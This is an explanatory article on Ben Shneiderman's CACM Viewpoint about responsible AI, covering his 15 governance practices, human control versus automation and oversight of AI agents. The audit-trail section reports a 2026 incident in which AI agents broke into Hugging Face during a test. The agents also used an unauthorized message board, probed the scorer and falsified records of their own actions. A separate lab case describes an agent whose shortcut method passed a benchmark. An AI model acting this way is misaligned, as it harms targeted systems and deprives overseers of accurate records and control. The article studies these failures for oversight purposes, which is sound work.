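# Ben Shneiderman in Communications of the ACM: human control and the governance of AI

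## What Shneiderman wrote in Communications of the ACM, and for whom

*Responsible AI: Bridging from Ethics to Practice*, by the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, appeared in the August 2021 issue of *Communications of the ACM* (CACM), volume 64, issue 8, pages 32 to 35. It is a Viewpoint, the magazine's format for short opinion pieces. Shneiderman proposes 15 practices for making AI systems reliable, safe and trustworthy, and sorts them by who would have to carry them out: the team that builds a system, the organization that employs the team, or outside bodies that oversee a whole industry. The practices are part of a larger program he calls human-centered AI, meaning AI that extends what people can do and leaves them in control of it and responsible for the results.

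Shneiderman helped found the field of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how better design could help them. His best-known idea is direct manipulation, in which people click, drag and slide visible objects on a screen, see the result at once and can undo it. Earlier users had to type commands. According to his University of Maryland home page, direct manipulation led to the clickable highlighted links of the web, and his work on information visualization (drawing large amounts of data so that people can see patterns in them) led to the treemap, a chart of nested rectangles. He directed Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory from its founding in 1983 until 2000 and has since retired.

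That background shows in the Viewpoint. Shneiderman keeps coming back to screens, controls and the people who use them, while other writers on AI ethics often begin with rights or the inner workings of algorithms.

Communications of the ACM (CACM) is the monthly print and online magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main association of computing professionals. Its readers work across computing and information technology, and industry leaders use it to argue about engineering problems, markets and public policy. Shneiderman also hoped to reach policymakers, but in CACM he mostly addressed colleagues who build AI systems or manage the people who do.

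### The gap between principles and practice

By 2021, according to Shneiderman, there were more than 400 policy documents on responsible AI. He calls the debate behind them a helpful foundation and does not dispute its conclusions. His concern is for the engineers and managers who have read the documents and now have to ship a product. They have deadlines and small budgets, work in markets that reward speed and performance, and want to know what to do today. A team that agrees AI should be fair still has to work out which data to test, who should test it, and how bad a result must be to delay a release.

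For the principles themselves he relies on a 2020 report from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues. It groups the principles into eight categories:

- fairness and non-discrimination
- privacy
- transparency and explainability
- accountability
- human control of technology
- safety and security
- promotion of human values
- professional responsibility

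Shneiderman arranged the 15 practices by who acts, rather than giving instructions for each of these eight principles in turn. Bias testing clearly matches fairness, and explainable user interfaces match explainability. Accountability comes up in several places. Privacy has no practice of its own, though Shneiderman names it near the end among the things his recommendations could improve. A reader interested in one particular principle may have to look elsewhere for the procedure.

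Four short themes come before the recommendations, and between them they give the outlook from which he wrote the list.

- **Ethics and Design.** Ethical principles need design decisions to go with them, in a form that engineering teams, business managers, industry leaders and policymakers can use.
- **Autonomous Algorithms and Human Control.** Shneiderman welcomes efficient algorithms that act on their own, but wants control panels with which users and supervisors can prevent damage, and he thinks that two influential reports of 2019 and 2020 put their weight on the machine's autonomy.
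- **Humans in the Group; Computers in the Loop.** The title turns round the usual phrase "human in the loop": people belong in groups with other people, and a computer serves them better as an appliance they can understand than as a supposed teammate.
- **Explainable AI and Comprehensible AI.** Telling someone why a bank refused a mortgage is useful, and so is an interface that lets people explore the possible decisions for themselves, which can prevent the confusion in the first place.

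All four amount to supplementing the technical work on AI with user experience design, the craft of fitting a product to its users.

### Fifteen recommendations at three levels

Shneiderman (2020) had already set out the list on a single page in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, in October of that year. He kept the same 15 items in the same order in the CACM Viewpoint.

| Level and aim | Who acts | Practices |
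|---|---|---|
| **Team:** reliable systems through sound software engineering | Software engineers, designers, developers and their managers | 1. Audit trails and analysis tools<br>2. Software engineering workflows<br>3. Verification and validation testing<br>4. Bias testing to enhance fairness<br>5. Explainable user interfaces |
| **Organization:** safety culture through management strategies | Company leaders and managers | 6. Leadership commitment to safety<br>7. Hiring and training oriented to safety<br>8. Extensive reporting of failures and near misses<br>9. Internal review boards for problems and future plans<br>10. Alignment with industry standard practices |
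| **Industry:** trustworthy certification through independent oversight | Governments, auditors, insurers, civil society groups, professional bodies and research institutes | 11. Government interventions and regulation<br>12. External audits by accounting firms<br>13. Insurance companies that compensate for AI failures<br>14. Non-governmental and civil society organizations<br>15. Professional organizations and research institutes |

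The makers of a system can do less on their own about the items further down the table. A team could start keeping audit trails next week if its manager allowed the time, but it cannot get an insurer just by deciding to. The wording also changes. The first ten items are mostly actions, while the last two only name kinds of organization, so a reader has to go to the text under the heading to learn what Shneiderman wants from them.

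At the end of his discussion of the team level, Shneiderman reports skeptics' complaint that team-level practices are luxuries when innovation moves this fast. At the end of the organization level, he reports the worry that a company's commitment to safety will be modest and will not last. He answers each in one to three sentences, about as much as a four-page article allows.

The sorting into levels was less settled than it looks in the table. On the web page for his whole project, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2022) describes a talk from June 2021, two months before the Viewpoint's issue date, in which government regulation and independent oversight were separate headings. In CACM, government regulation is one of five kinds of oversight. The difference matters because a government can compel a company to act, and a professional association usually can't.

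### An opinion article that summarizes a longer paper

The ACM Digital Library labels *Responsible AI* "Opinion" and "Un-reviewed", meaning that no referees checked the argument before publication. This is not unusual for an opinion article. Shneiderman describes the Viewpoint as a brief introduction to his longer article, "Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice", and sends readers there for detailed descriptions and most of the references. The 31-page article appeared in October 2020 in *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems*, a research journal, and the University of Maryland's *Publications of Ben Shneiderman* lists it among his refereed work.

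Peer review of the longer article offers only limited reassurance. Referees can judge whether an argument is sound and well documented, but not whether an AI company that adopts the 15 practices will have fewer accidents, because nobody had tested that. In CACM Shneiderman supports his list largely with precedents from other fields: flight recorders, hospital review boards, financial audits and building codes. Several of these have long records in their own fields, but how well they carry over to software that learns from data remains unclear. Shneiderman acknowledges this, presenting the recommendations as a way to "provoke discussions" that might lead to validated and widely used practices.

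Research Features, a magazine that presents researchers' work to a general readership, covered the longer article with Shneiderman's help. Its coverage includes two caveats that the Viewpoint omits: each recommendation still needs research and testing to validate it, and no industry is likely to implement all 15. Shneiderman expected wide adoption to take decades.

The magazine also gives two of his reasons why full adoption would be hard. First, testing the components does not show how a complete system will behave, whether it is a self-driving car, a social media platform or a hospital's electronic records, so the whole needs a higher level of oversight than its parts. Second, a complete system contains chips, development tools, training data and web services from many providers, and any of these can change from one day to the next, so a review may become somewhat inaccurate within days.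 Anyone trying to govern AI would face both difficulties, whatever they thought of this list.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, an article in another journal, went further and forecast that some people would challenge his ideas, others would refine them, and quantitative and qualitative research would validate them. The last part seems a bit optimistic, since research could also show that some of the 15 don't work, or that a practice works in hospitals but not in software firms.

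The Viewpoint is part of a larger body of writing, and on his project page Shneiderman divides the groundwork among three papers. In one, he separates human control from automation, so that a design can have a great deal of both. In another, he distinguishes the aim of imitating people from the aim of making useful things, and warns designers against letting the first guide the second. The third contains the 15 recommendations. The Viewpoint condenses this third paper, and its opening themes draw a little on the other two, so they can read like conclusions argued elsewhere. Oxford University Press published a book, *Human-Centered AI*, in February 2022 that expanded on all of this work.

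The Digital Library counted 1,793 downloads of the short version in the twelve months to mid-February 2025, three and a half years after publication, with 246 of them in the last six weeks. Works that cite it include a literature review of responsible AI practices in real-world settings, a paper on how to generate guidelines for people in technical and non-technical roles, and a CACM article on the European Union's AI Act. The downloads and citations suggest that the Viewpoint reached readers close to the ones Shneiderman had in mind, but they don't show whether any team changed how it works.

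### His other articles in the magazine

Shneiderman had been writing for CACM for almost half a century by then. His entry in dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, lists 28 CACM articles between 1973 and 2021, including co-authored ones. The early ones are technical, and several report research on programmers. A 1977 article investigated whether detailed flowcharts help them, and one from 1983 dealt with indentation and how well people understand a program. He therefore knew how to test a recommendation about working practice, so inexperience with experiments does not explain the lack of such tests for the 15 recommendations.

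From the 1990s his contributions turn more often to computing and society. He wrote about the "info superhighway" in 1995, and in 2002 about the new challenges for computing professionals, an article that the University of Maryland's *Essays by Ben Shneiderman* describes as a response to the attacks of September 11. But as of May 2025 the Viewpoint was his only article in CACM on the governance of AI. These are the ones that bear on its subject:

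- "The Limits of Speech Recognition" (September 2000), on where speech falls short as a way of operating computers.
- "Designing Trust into Online Experiences" (December 2000), on how the makers of online services can earn their users' trust.
- "Responsible AI: Bridging from Ethics to Practice" (August 2021), the Viewpoint.

The two-decade gap is a little misleading, because he was publishing on related questions elsewhere. dblp lists a 2007 article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, "Human Responsibility for Autonomous Agents". In 2016 he argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that faulty, biased or malicious algorithms require independent oversight. In July 2021, within weeks of the Viewpoint, he published an article on independent audits of AI safety in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with Gregory Falco and 18 others. The ACM also published his short briefing "Safer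 Algorithmic Systems" in 2023, though not in the magazine.

Since May 2025 he appears to have published no articles, letters or blog posts in CACM. In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, dated April 30, 2026, however, Shneiderman (2026) disagrees with a September 2024 CACM article by Ryen White on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction between steps. White expects agents to transform how people search for information, partly because users would no longer have to break large tasks into smaller ones themselves.

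Shneiderman wants to help users say what they want from ChatGPT and similar systems. He says the blank box into which they type requests offers almost no hint of what they could ask for. By his account, ChatGPT has 25 built-in writing styles that most users don't know exist. He proposes keeping the box and adding a panel of choices under it for goal, style, tone and format, following the old principle of interface design that people recognize an option more easily than they recall it. The paper includes a mock-up of the panel but no trial with users. As with the 15 recommendations, he leaves the testing to others, and he quotes the information scientist Chirag Shah, who suggested a competition to build a useful search interface that is measurably better for learning than the blank box.

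## Deciding what to automate and how people stay in control

Before anyone can keep records of an AI system or audit it, a designer has to decide how much the system will do by itself and what its users can still change. Shneiderman treats these as two separate questions, though engineers have often treated them as one, and much of what he says about AI agents follows from this distinction.

### One scale or two

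In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help and a person makes every decision. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts and then reports to the person. It reports less at higher levels, until at level 10 it decides everything and leaves the person out.

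On this scale, more automation always means less human control. The Society of Automotive Engineers built the same trade-off into its levels for self-driving cars, which run from 0 (the driver controls everything) to 5 (the car can drive wherever a person could). Shneiderman thinks the trade-off is unnecessary, though he admits he has repeated it in his own writing. Even Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the scale's levels more seriously than expected.

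Shneiderman's alternative, from February 2020, puts automation on one axis and human control on the other. A phone camera is high on both. It sets the aperture and corrects for shaking hands, while the photographer previews the picture, decides when to shoot and can touch the screen to move the focus.

Shneiderman's most detailed example is a device that gives pain medicine to patients after surgery or in a hospice. He describes four designs, one for each combination of high or low human control and high or low automation.

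| Human control | Automation | Typical cases | The pain-relief device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals |
| Low | High | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers | A machine picks the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| High | Low | Cycling, baking, playing the piano | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. A lock blocks the next one for 6 to 10 minutes and caps the total over 1 to 4 hours |
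| High | High | Phone cameras, elevators | The patient squeezes the trigger, software works out a safe dose and the device explains its limits. A hospital control center monitors hundreds of devices |

A machine that picks doses by itself has no sensor that can measure how much pain the patient feels, so the patient's trigger supplies information as well as control. But a patient could overdose if the trigger had no lock, so even the design with high control and low automation stops the patient from taking too much.

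The design that scores high on both axes arguably gives the patient less control than the plain trigger did, because squeezing its trigger delivers whatever dose the software has worked out. It counts as high control mainly if one includes what the hospital staff can do. Shneiderman offers no way to measure either axis, and he names objective measures of control and autonomy as an important direction for research. Without them, two designers could put the same product in different corners.

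He also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. His example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice. Its automatic flight-control system relied on a single sensor, and its designers believed the system could not fail. They left it out of the manual, and pilots got no training in how to override it. Too much human control is also dangerous because people make deadly mistakes, which Shneiderman regards as failures of design. Good design can prevent such mistakes. For example, a jet's reverse thrusters engage only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

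Shneiderman wants high human control and high automation together for complex and poorly understood tasks, but not for every task. Nobody could trigger an airbag by hand in time, and people who bake for pleasure don't want a machine to do it for them. He expects computers to take over more of a task as its conditions become standardized, as they did with elevators. He supports more automation, in a form that people can steer.

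### The case against putting autonomy first

In the CACM Viewpoint, Shneiderman questioned the emphasis on autonomy in two reports, "Assured Autonomy" from the Computing Research Association and "Ethically Aligned Design" from the engineering society IEEE. His response was mild, since he mainly wanted to add control panels. He argued that drones became more effective as remotely piloted aircraft, and that NASA's Mars rovers move autonomously while a room full of operators manages the mission as a whole.

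The Mars rovers are the better example. A radio signal takes minutes to reach them, so nobody on Earth can steer one around a rock in real time. Operators choose the destination and the software steers, so people keep control without having to react as fast as the machine.

He is much harsher in *Human-Centered AI*, a 2021 essay for the policy magazine Issues in Science and Technology. He calls it dangerous to start from machine autonomy, and blames that approach for stock market flash crashes, missile failures in the second Iraq War, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and the two Boeing crashes. He adds that it worsens hidden bias in decisions about mortgages, jobs and parole.

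Some of the problems Shneiderman lists are better evidence for human control than others. Bias usually comes from the data or the goal, so a loan officer in full control of a biased scoring tool would still get biased scores. The accidents are better evidence, but he doesn't compare them with the accidents people cause when they are in control, which is the comparison that matters for cars.

Shneiderman argues that people have to be able to anticipate what their automation will do because they, not the machine, will answer for the results. So he dislikes calling computers teammates, partners or collaborators, which suggests that a machine could share the blame. He prefers "supertool", meaning a powerful system that remains under its user's control.

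Shneiderman prefers interfaces that people can understand as they use them over explanations that come afterwards. For example, a mortgage applicant could move a slider for the size of the deposit and watch the decision change, so she may never need to ask why the bank refused her. This works best when the decision depends on a few things the applicant can see. A bank might also worry that people would use the slider to game the system.

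In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, another CACM opinion article, Sellen and Horvitz offer a compromise between treating AI as a tool and treating it as a teammate. A co-pilot can have some agency and take over tasks when needed, but the human pilot gives the directions, makes the critical decisions and carries the responsibility. Sellen and Horvitz also concede that a machine may be more accurate than a person at some predictions and diagnoses, so giving a human the final say won't always improve the result. This weakens a defense of human control based purely on safety more than it weakens Shneiderman's appeal to responsibility.

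### The 1997 debate with Pattie Maes

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated whether people should operate software themselves or delegate tasks to it. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, built software agents, which are programs that learn a user's interests, run in the background and act without waiting for a command.

Maes argued that computing had changed. A personal computer used to hold only what its owner had put there, but the web was vast, disorganized and different every day. Most of its new users had no training, and they had more and more to keep track of. She thought extra sliders and buttons would not fix that, and that overloaded people delegate. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, could sell a used CD for its owner, who might tell it to ask $12, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months. Maes was happy to give up control over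 such details, and said she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it.

Shneiderman answered with a chart of 4,700 young offenders, on which some odd lines turned out to be drug arrests from one county on one day. He argued that it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that the eye picks up at once. But he conceded "half a point" by accepting that adaptive algorithms could work out of sight, like those in a car engine, as long as what the user sees stays predictable.

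By the end, their positions were close. Maes said that agents complement good interfaces, and that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman said he could have written her closing slide himself. But he still objected to the language of intelligent agents, which he thought led designers to neglect the interface and the public to blame the computer.

Maes limited her work and her claim to tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, would do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Her reasons for delegating still apply to today's AI agents, but these agents can delete files and move money, so their mistakes can do much more harm.

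The debate also covered speech, the subject of Shneiderman's CACM article of September 2000. He said that speaking a command takes up short-term and working memory that the user needs for the problem, while pointing leaves more of it free. He made exceptions for disabled users and for people whose hands or eyes are busy. He also said that natural language interfaces had not succeeded, which was fair in 1997 but looks wrong since ChatGPT.

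### Search agents and "just a tool"

In *Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents* (CACM, September 2024), Ryen White makes a case much like Maes's. Someone planning a vacation in Paris has one large goal, which breaks down into smaller tasks and then into a long series of queries and clicks. With a traditional search engine, the traveler has to break down the goal and put the results together, whereas an agent takes the goal and returns a finished answer.

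White acknowledges that people who no longer dig through sources may learn less. They also give up all control over writing the answer and some control over the queries, though they gain control over how to describe the task. Citing Shneiderman's 2022 book, he says designers should increase both automation and human control, which he doesn't consider zero-sum. He thinks agents should take control only with permission.

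The two men therefore share the framework and differ mostly about the interface. White calls natural language an "expressive and powerful means" of telling a search system what one wants. Shneiderman (2026) proposed his panel of choices in a keynote, which he described a week later in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a message to his mailing list on March 30. Further panels would appear as the user refines the request, and AI could set the defaults and make recommendations. He modeled the panels on ordinary booking sites for restaurants, flights and hotels.

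Before the conference, Shneiderman had written to Chirag Shah that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah agreed, and wished he had used the word "supertool" himself, but thought the phrase might understate the effects of these machines. He replied that AI systems reshape what their users believe they know, which a hammer does not, and that they also reduce people's motivation to learn and obscure who is accountable. He attributed these effects to the systems being "deployed as if" they had agency.

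Shah's objection seems right, and the control panel answers only part of it. Removing the suggestion of a humanlike agent may help users remember who is responsible. But buttons for tone and format mainly change how an answer looks and don't help a reader tell whether it is true. White wrote to Shneiderman afterwards that questions of control were especially interesting now that AI was taking on long, complex tasks and coordinating several agents. A panel that shapes the request gives users little control over what happens an hour into such a task.

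### Whether people can oversee AI agents

Shneiderman's remarks on weapons show how hard it is to keep both human control and automation high when a system works faster than a person can follow. In 2020 he grouped defensive weapons with airbags, as systems that leave no time for anyone to intervene. A year later, in Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that no weapons system should be fully autonomous. Both can be true if people set the weapon's limits beforehand and can switch it off, but human control then no longer means control over each action.

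"Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper about industrial plants and cockpits, is the classic statement of the problem, and Sellen and Horvitz draw on it for their advice on AI. Automation turns people from operators into monitors, and people are bad at monitoring. In one study, even highly motivated subjects struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. When something goes wrong, people have to take over a situation they haven't been following, with skills that have faded from disuse. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, the pilot became disoriented, and the plane plunged 30,000 feet. Shneiderman's 2020 paper lists fading skills and vigilance among the difficult questions that remain.

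Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's irony to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to supervise the agent while getting work done, and they approve one request after another until approving becomes a habit. They also lose practice because the agent does the work that used to keep their skills fresh. The paper also warns of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

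This is a position paper, and it predicts the feedback loop rather than reporting an observed one. Some of the evidence for lasting harm comes from other uses of AI, such as brain recordings of people writing essays with a chatbot, and some comes from developers' own accounts. The paper also responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. That difference seems real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to cope with agents.

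Under their proposals, users can write down their own view before they see the agent's, or review a finished batch of work instead of approving every step. Employers can plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotate staff, and have people regularly do the task without AI. But timing how long a reviewer spends on each approval is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

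Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe cases from a computational biology lab that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the benchmark. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

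Reviewing an agent's work can be a large job. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. Passi and Singh argue that users need to understand the system, see its actions and have some control over it before they can intervene in time, and that builders tend to provide the controls first.

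The lab also had a good example of a helpful display. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher plots both and can tell quickly whether the data still look like a walking fly. This is close to what Shneiderman has said about visual displays since the 1990s. But the plot doesn't reveal every error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the legs on the plot will still alternate.

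The fruit fly cases all come from one lab, whose team examines the agents' work afterwards, so they are better evidence about review than about live monitoring. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found four kinds of oversight among software developers: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs and reviewing the result. Samir Passi co-authored all three works on agents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

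Setting limits in advance looks like the most promising of the four for a fast system, since nobody has to keep up with the system as it runs. But the biologists worried that a very detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the task, because the scientist would already have done the thinking. In one small experiment, the agent did a little worse with a sparse prompt than with a detailed one, but the detailed prompt cost more to run.

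One person may still be able to direct many machines. Shneiderman's hospital control center would monitor hundreds of pain-relief devices, which seems feasible because the devices are alike, each has a fixed dose limit, and staff know what a normal reading looks like. AI agents are harder to supervise because they may take different steps each time they do the same task.

A check that doesn't depend on anyone's attention helps a great deal. In mathematics, a proof checker tests every step of a formal proof, so one person could set many agents to work and never read their messages, provided she checked that they had proved the right statement. The fruit fly benchmark, however, checked only the final numbers, and a bad method passed.

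A fast agent can be high on both of Shneiderman's axes if control means setting its limits, testing its work independently and being able to undo what it did, but not if control means following every step. In his design principles, he calls for actions that are "rapid, incremental, and reversible", and reversibility is probably the most important of these for agents. A user can throw away a bad edit to a copy of a file, but may not be able to get back a payment that the agent has already sent.

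## Building reliable systems and a safety culture

The first of Shneiderman's ten recommendations for teams and their managers is meant to help the people responsible for an AI system find out what happened after it has done something nobody can undo. Most of the others aim to make such events rarer.

### Audit trails

An audit trail records a system's actions so that analysts can reconstruct failures. Shneiderman's slogan for it is a "flight data recorder for every robot". In his June 2021 talk, he said the recorder was useful for analyzing failures, understanding near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and deciding what needs maintenance before it breaks.

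Before Shneiderman, Winfield and Jirotka proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that robots continuously record their sensor readings and internal status. Their project later tested model recorders on two kinds of robot and drafted an open standard, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

For software that learns from data, a useful record would include more than sensor readings. It would also cover the input, the instructions, the version of the model and its settings, the output, every action the system took in other software, and whatever a person approved or overrode. Without the version number, nobody can rerun the decision, because the company may have updated the model since. According to Research Features' summary of his longer 2020 paper, Shneiderman also calls for a history of who designed, coded, tested and revised the system.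 That history can show which change caused a failure recorded in the log.

Stock market flash crashes have cost billions of dollars within minutes, but Shneiderman noted in February 2020 that market managers with adequate logs of the trades can often repair the damage. Asking a team to reconstruct one of its system's decisions from last month is an easy way to find out whether the team lacks an audit trail.

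Investigators attempted a much harder reconstruction in August 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on two records. The first was a copy of an unauthorized message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

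By tracing messages to the agents that had written and read them, the investigators worked out how the agents had divided the work and why about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions. Its data covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique but could not rule out subtler ones.

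Unlike an airplane, an AI agent could tamper with its recorder, so the recorder has to be out of the agent's reach. AI investigators could also have an advantage over crash investigators, because they can run the same system again. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to do this with every model involved in an incident. In this case they could not, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and restricted access to it.

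Shneiderman admits that audit trails take effort up front, but expects reductions in injuries, damage and costs to offset it. Reading the trails is also expensive. To investigate the AI attack on Hugging Face, METR used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, mostly to have AI agents read transcripts too long for people to read. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators overlooked for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as METR, but Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed some matters.

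### Workflows and testing

Shneiderman's second recommendation is that machine-learning teams spend more time finding out what users need and collecting, cleaning and labeling data. He also wants them to plot the data and look for gaps, odd clusters and missing values before training a model. This should catch errors that the model would otherwise learn. If nobody on a team can say where its training data came from or who labeled it, the team has probably skipped this work.

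The third recommendation is verification and validation, which test whether the system meets its specification and whether it does what its users need. Shneiderman asks for many benchmark tasks, separate data for each setting where people will use the system, and trials with typical users. A hospital tool tested only on patients from one city would not meet this recommendation, even if it scored highly.

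Testing a system once before release is not enough. Google Flu Trends predicted flu outbreaks well at first, but this did not last because its programmers had not anticipated how search algorithms and users' behavior would change. Google eventually withdrew it. Shneiderman's early list of practices called for "continuous review" of data quality and bias, but unfortunately the headings of the final 15 omit the word "continuous."

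The tests also need to be checked. The makers of the test OpenAI was running in July 2026 estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into by the permitted method. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

### Bias testing

Bias testing checks whether a system treats groups of people differently without good reason. In a hypothetical example, an employer's software selects 40 of 100 applicants from group A for interviews and 24 of 100 from group B.

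- Selection rate for group A: 40 / 100 = 0.40
- Selection rate for group B: 24 / 100 = 0.24
- Ratio of the two rates: 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60

US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rough guide for hiring. Under the rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign that a selection method may be harming a group. Here the software would have had to select 32 people from group B to reach 0.80, so the employer should investigate.

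But the ratio doesn't show what is wrong, or whether anything is. Suppose that 50 applicants in group A and 30 in group B were qualified, and that the software selected only qualified people. Then it selected 80% of the qualified applicants in each group (40 of 50 and 24 of 30), and the whole gap comes from differences between the people who applied. Now suppose that each group had 50 qualified applicants and the software again selected 40 of them in group A and 24 in group B. The ratio is still 0.60, but the software selected 80% of the qualified applicants in group A and only 48% in group B, which is a serious fault.

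To tell these cases apart, the team has to know who was qualified, which is often the hardest part. If it relies on past managers' ratings, any prejudice in them will carry over into the test. Small samples are also a problem. With 25 applicants in each group, selecting 10 from one and 6 from the other would also give a ratio of 0.60, but a gap of that size could easily be chance.

Passing the test also proves little. The employer could reach exactly 0.80 by selecting 32 people from group B at random, while turning away the best candidates in the group. The software could also treat both groups alike overall and still reject nearly all the older women in each.

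Shneiderman says ready-made toolkits can get the process started, but he also wants the people affected to take part. They may notice problems that a toolkit would miss, such as software that marks applicants down for years spent caring for children. A team that can give only an overall accuracy figure, with none for separate groups, has not done this work.

### Explanations and European law

The fifth recommendation is explainable interfaces, which show what a result depended on. They help developers find faulty data and errors more easily, and they let a customer whom a bank has refused learn why. Without such an interface, the employee who has to answer that customer won't know the reason either.

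*Responsible AI* adds a legal reason, saying that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires explanations of AI decisions and stipulates a "right to explanation". The one paper it cites for this claim, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), contradicts it. That paper states in its first paragraph that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation. It adds that such a right, even if binding, would cover only some decisions.

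Lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to explanation. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, accepted that no single provision has that name, but argued that the right is not "illusory", because Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to meaningful information about automated decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm is not enough, and the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and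 how. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. But the law firm Arthur Cox notes that the court had already read this condition broadly in 2023, when it held that a credit score counts as a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Shneiderman's claim was disputed when he made it and is now mostly right, though still too broad.

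In the paper he cited, Wachter and colleagues also proposed telling people what would have changed the result. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her loan because she earns £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. She can then contest the decision or try to meet the condition, and the bank doesn't have to describe the inner workings of its model. The court has since suggested something very similar. Shneiderman's interactive mortgage form goes further by letting applicants try out many such changes before they apply.

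### Leadership, hiring and training

The next five recommendations are for managers and make up what Shneiderman calls a safety culture. Leaders should state their commitment to safety often, fund it and deal openly with failures (recommendation 6). This should prevent situations in which everyone knows about a danger but assumes that the boss would rather not hear about it. If a manager praises safety at meetings but gives bonuses only for fast releases, staff learn that speed matters more.

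Companies should also mention safety in their job advertisements, hire people from fields such as health, organizational design or forensics, and train staff to recover from failures (recommendation 7). A company has neglected this training if the people on duty have never practiced shutting the system down.

The February 2023 briefing "Safer Algorithmic Systems" (ACM, 2023) gives much the same advice. It says a safety culture requires leadership from management, a focus on safety in hiring and training, safety-related practices and "continuous attention". It also acknowledges that no algorithmic system can be perfectly safe. According to VentureBeat, the briefing recommends two cybersecurity methods: "red team" tests, in which experts try to break a system, and rewards for users who report serious flaws. Shneiderman was the lead author, so the briefing shows that the ACM's policy council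 backed his view, not that someone else reached it independently.

### Reporting failures and near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, as NASA (2021) recounts, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the controllers in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but United had no way to warn other airlines.

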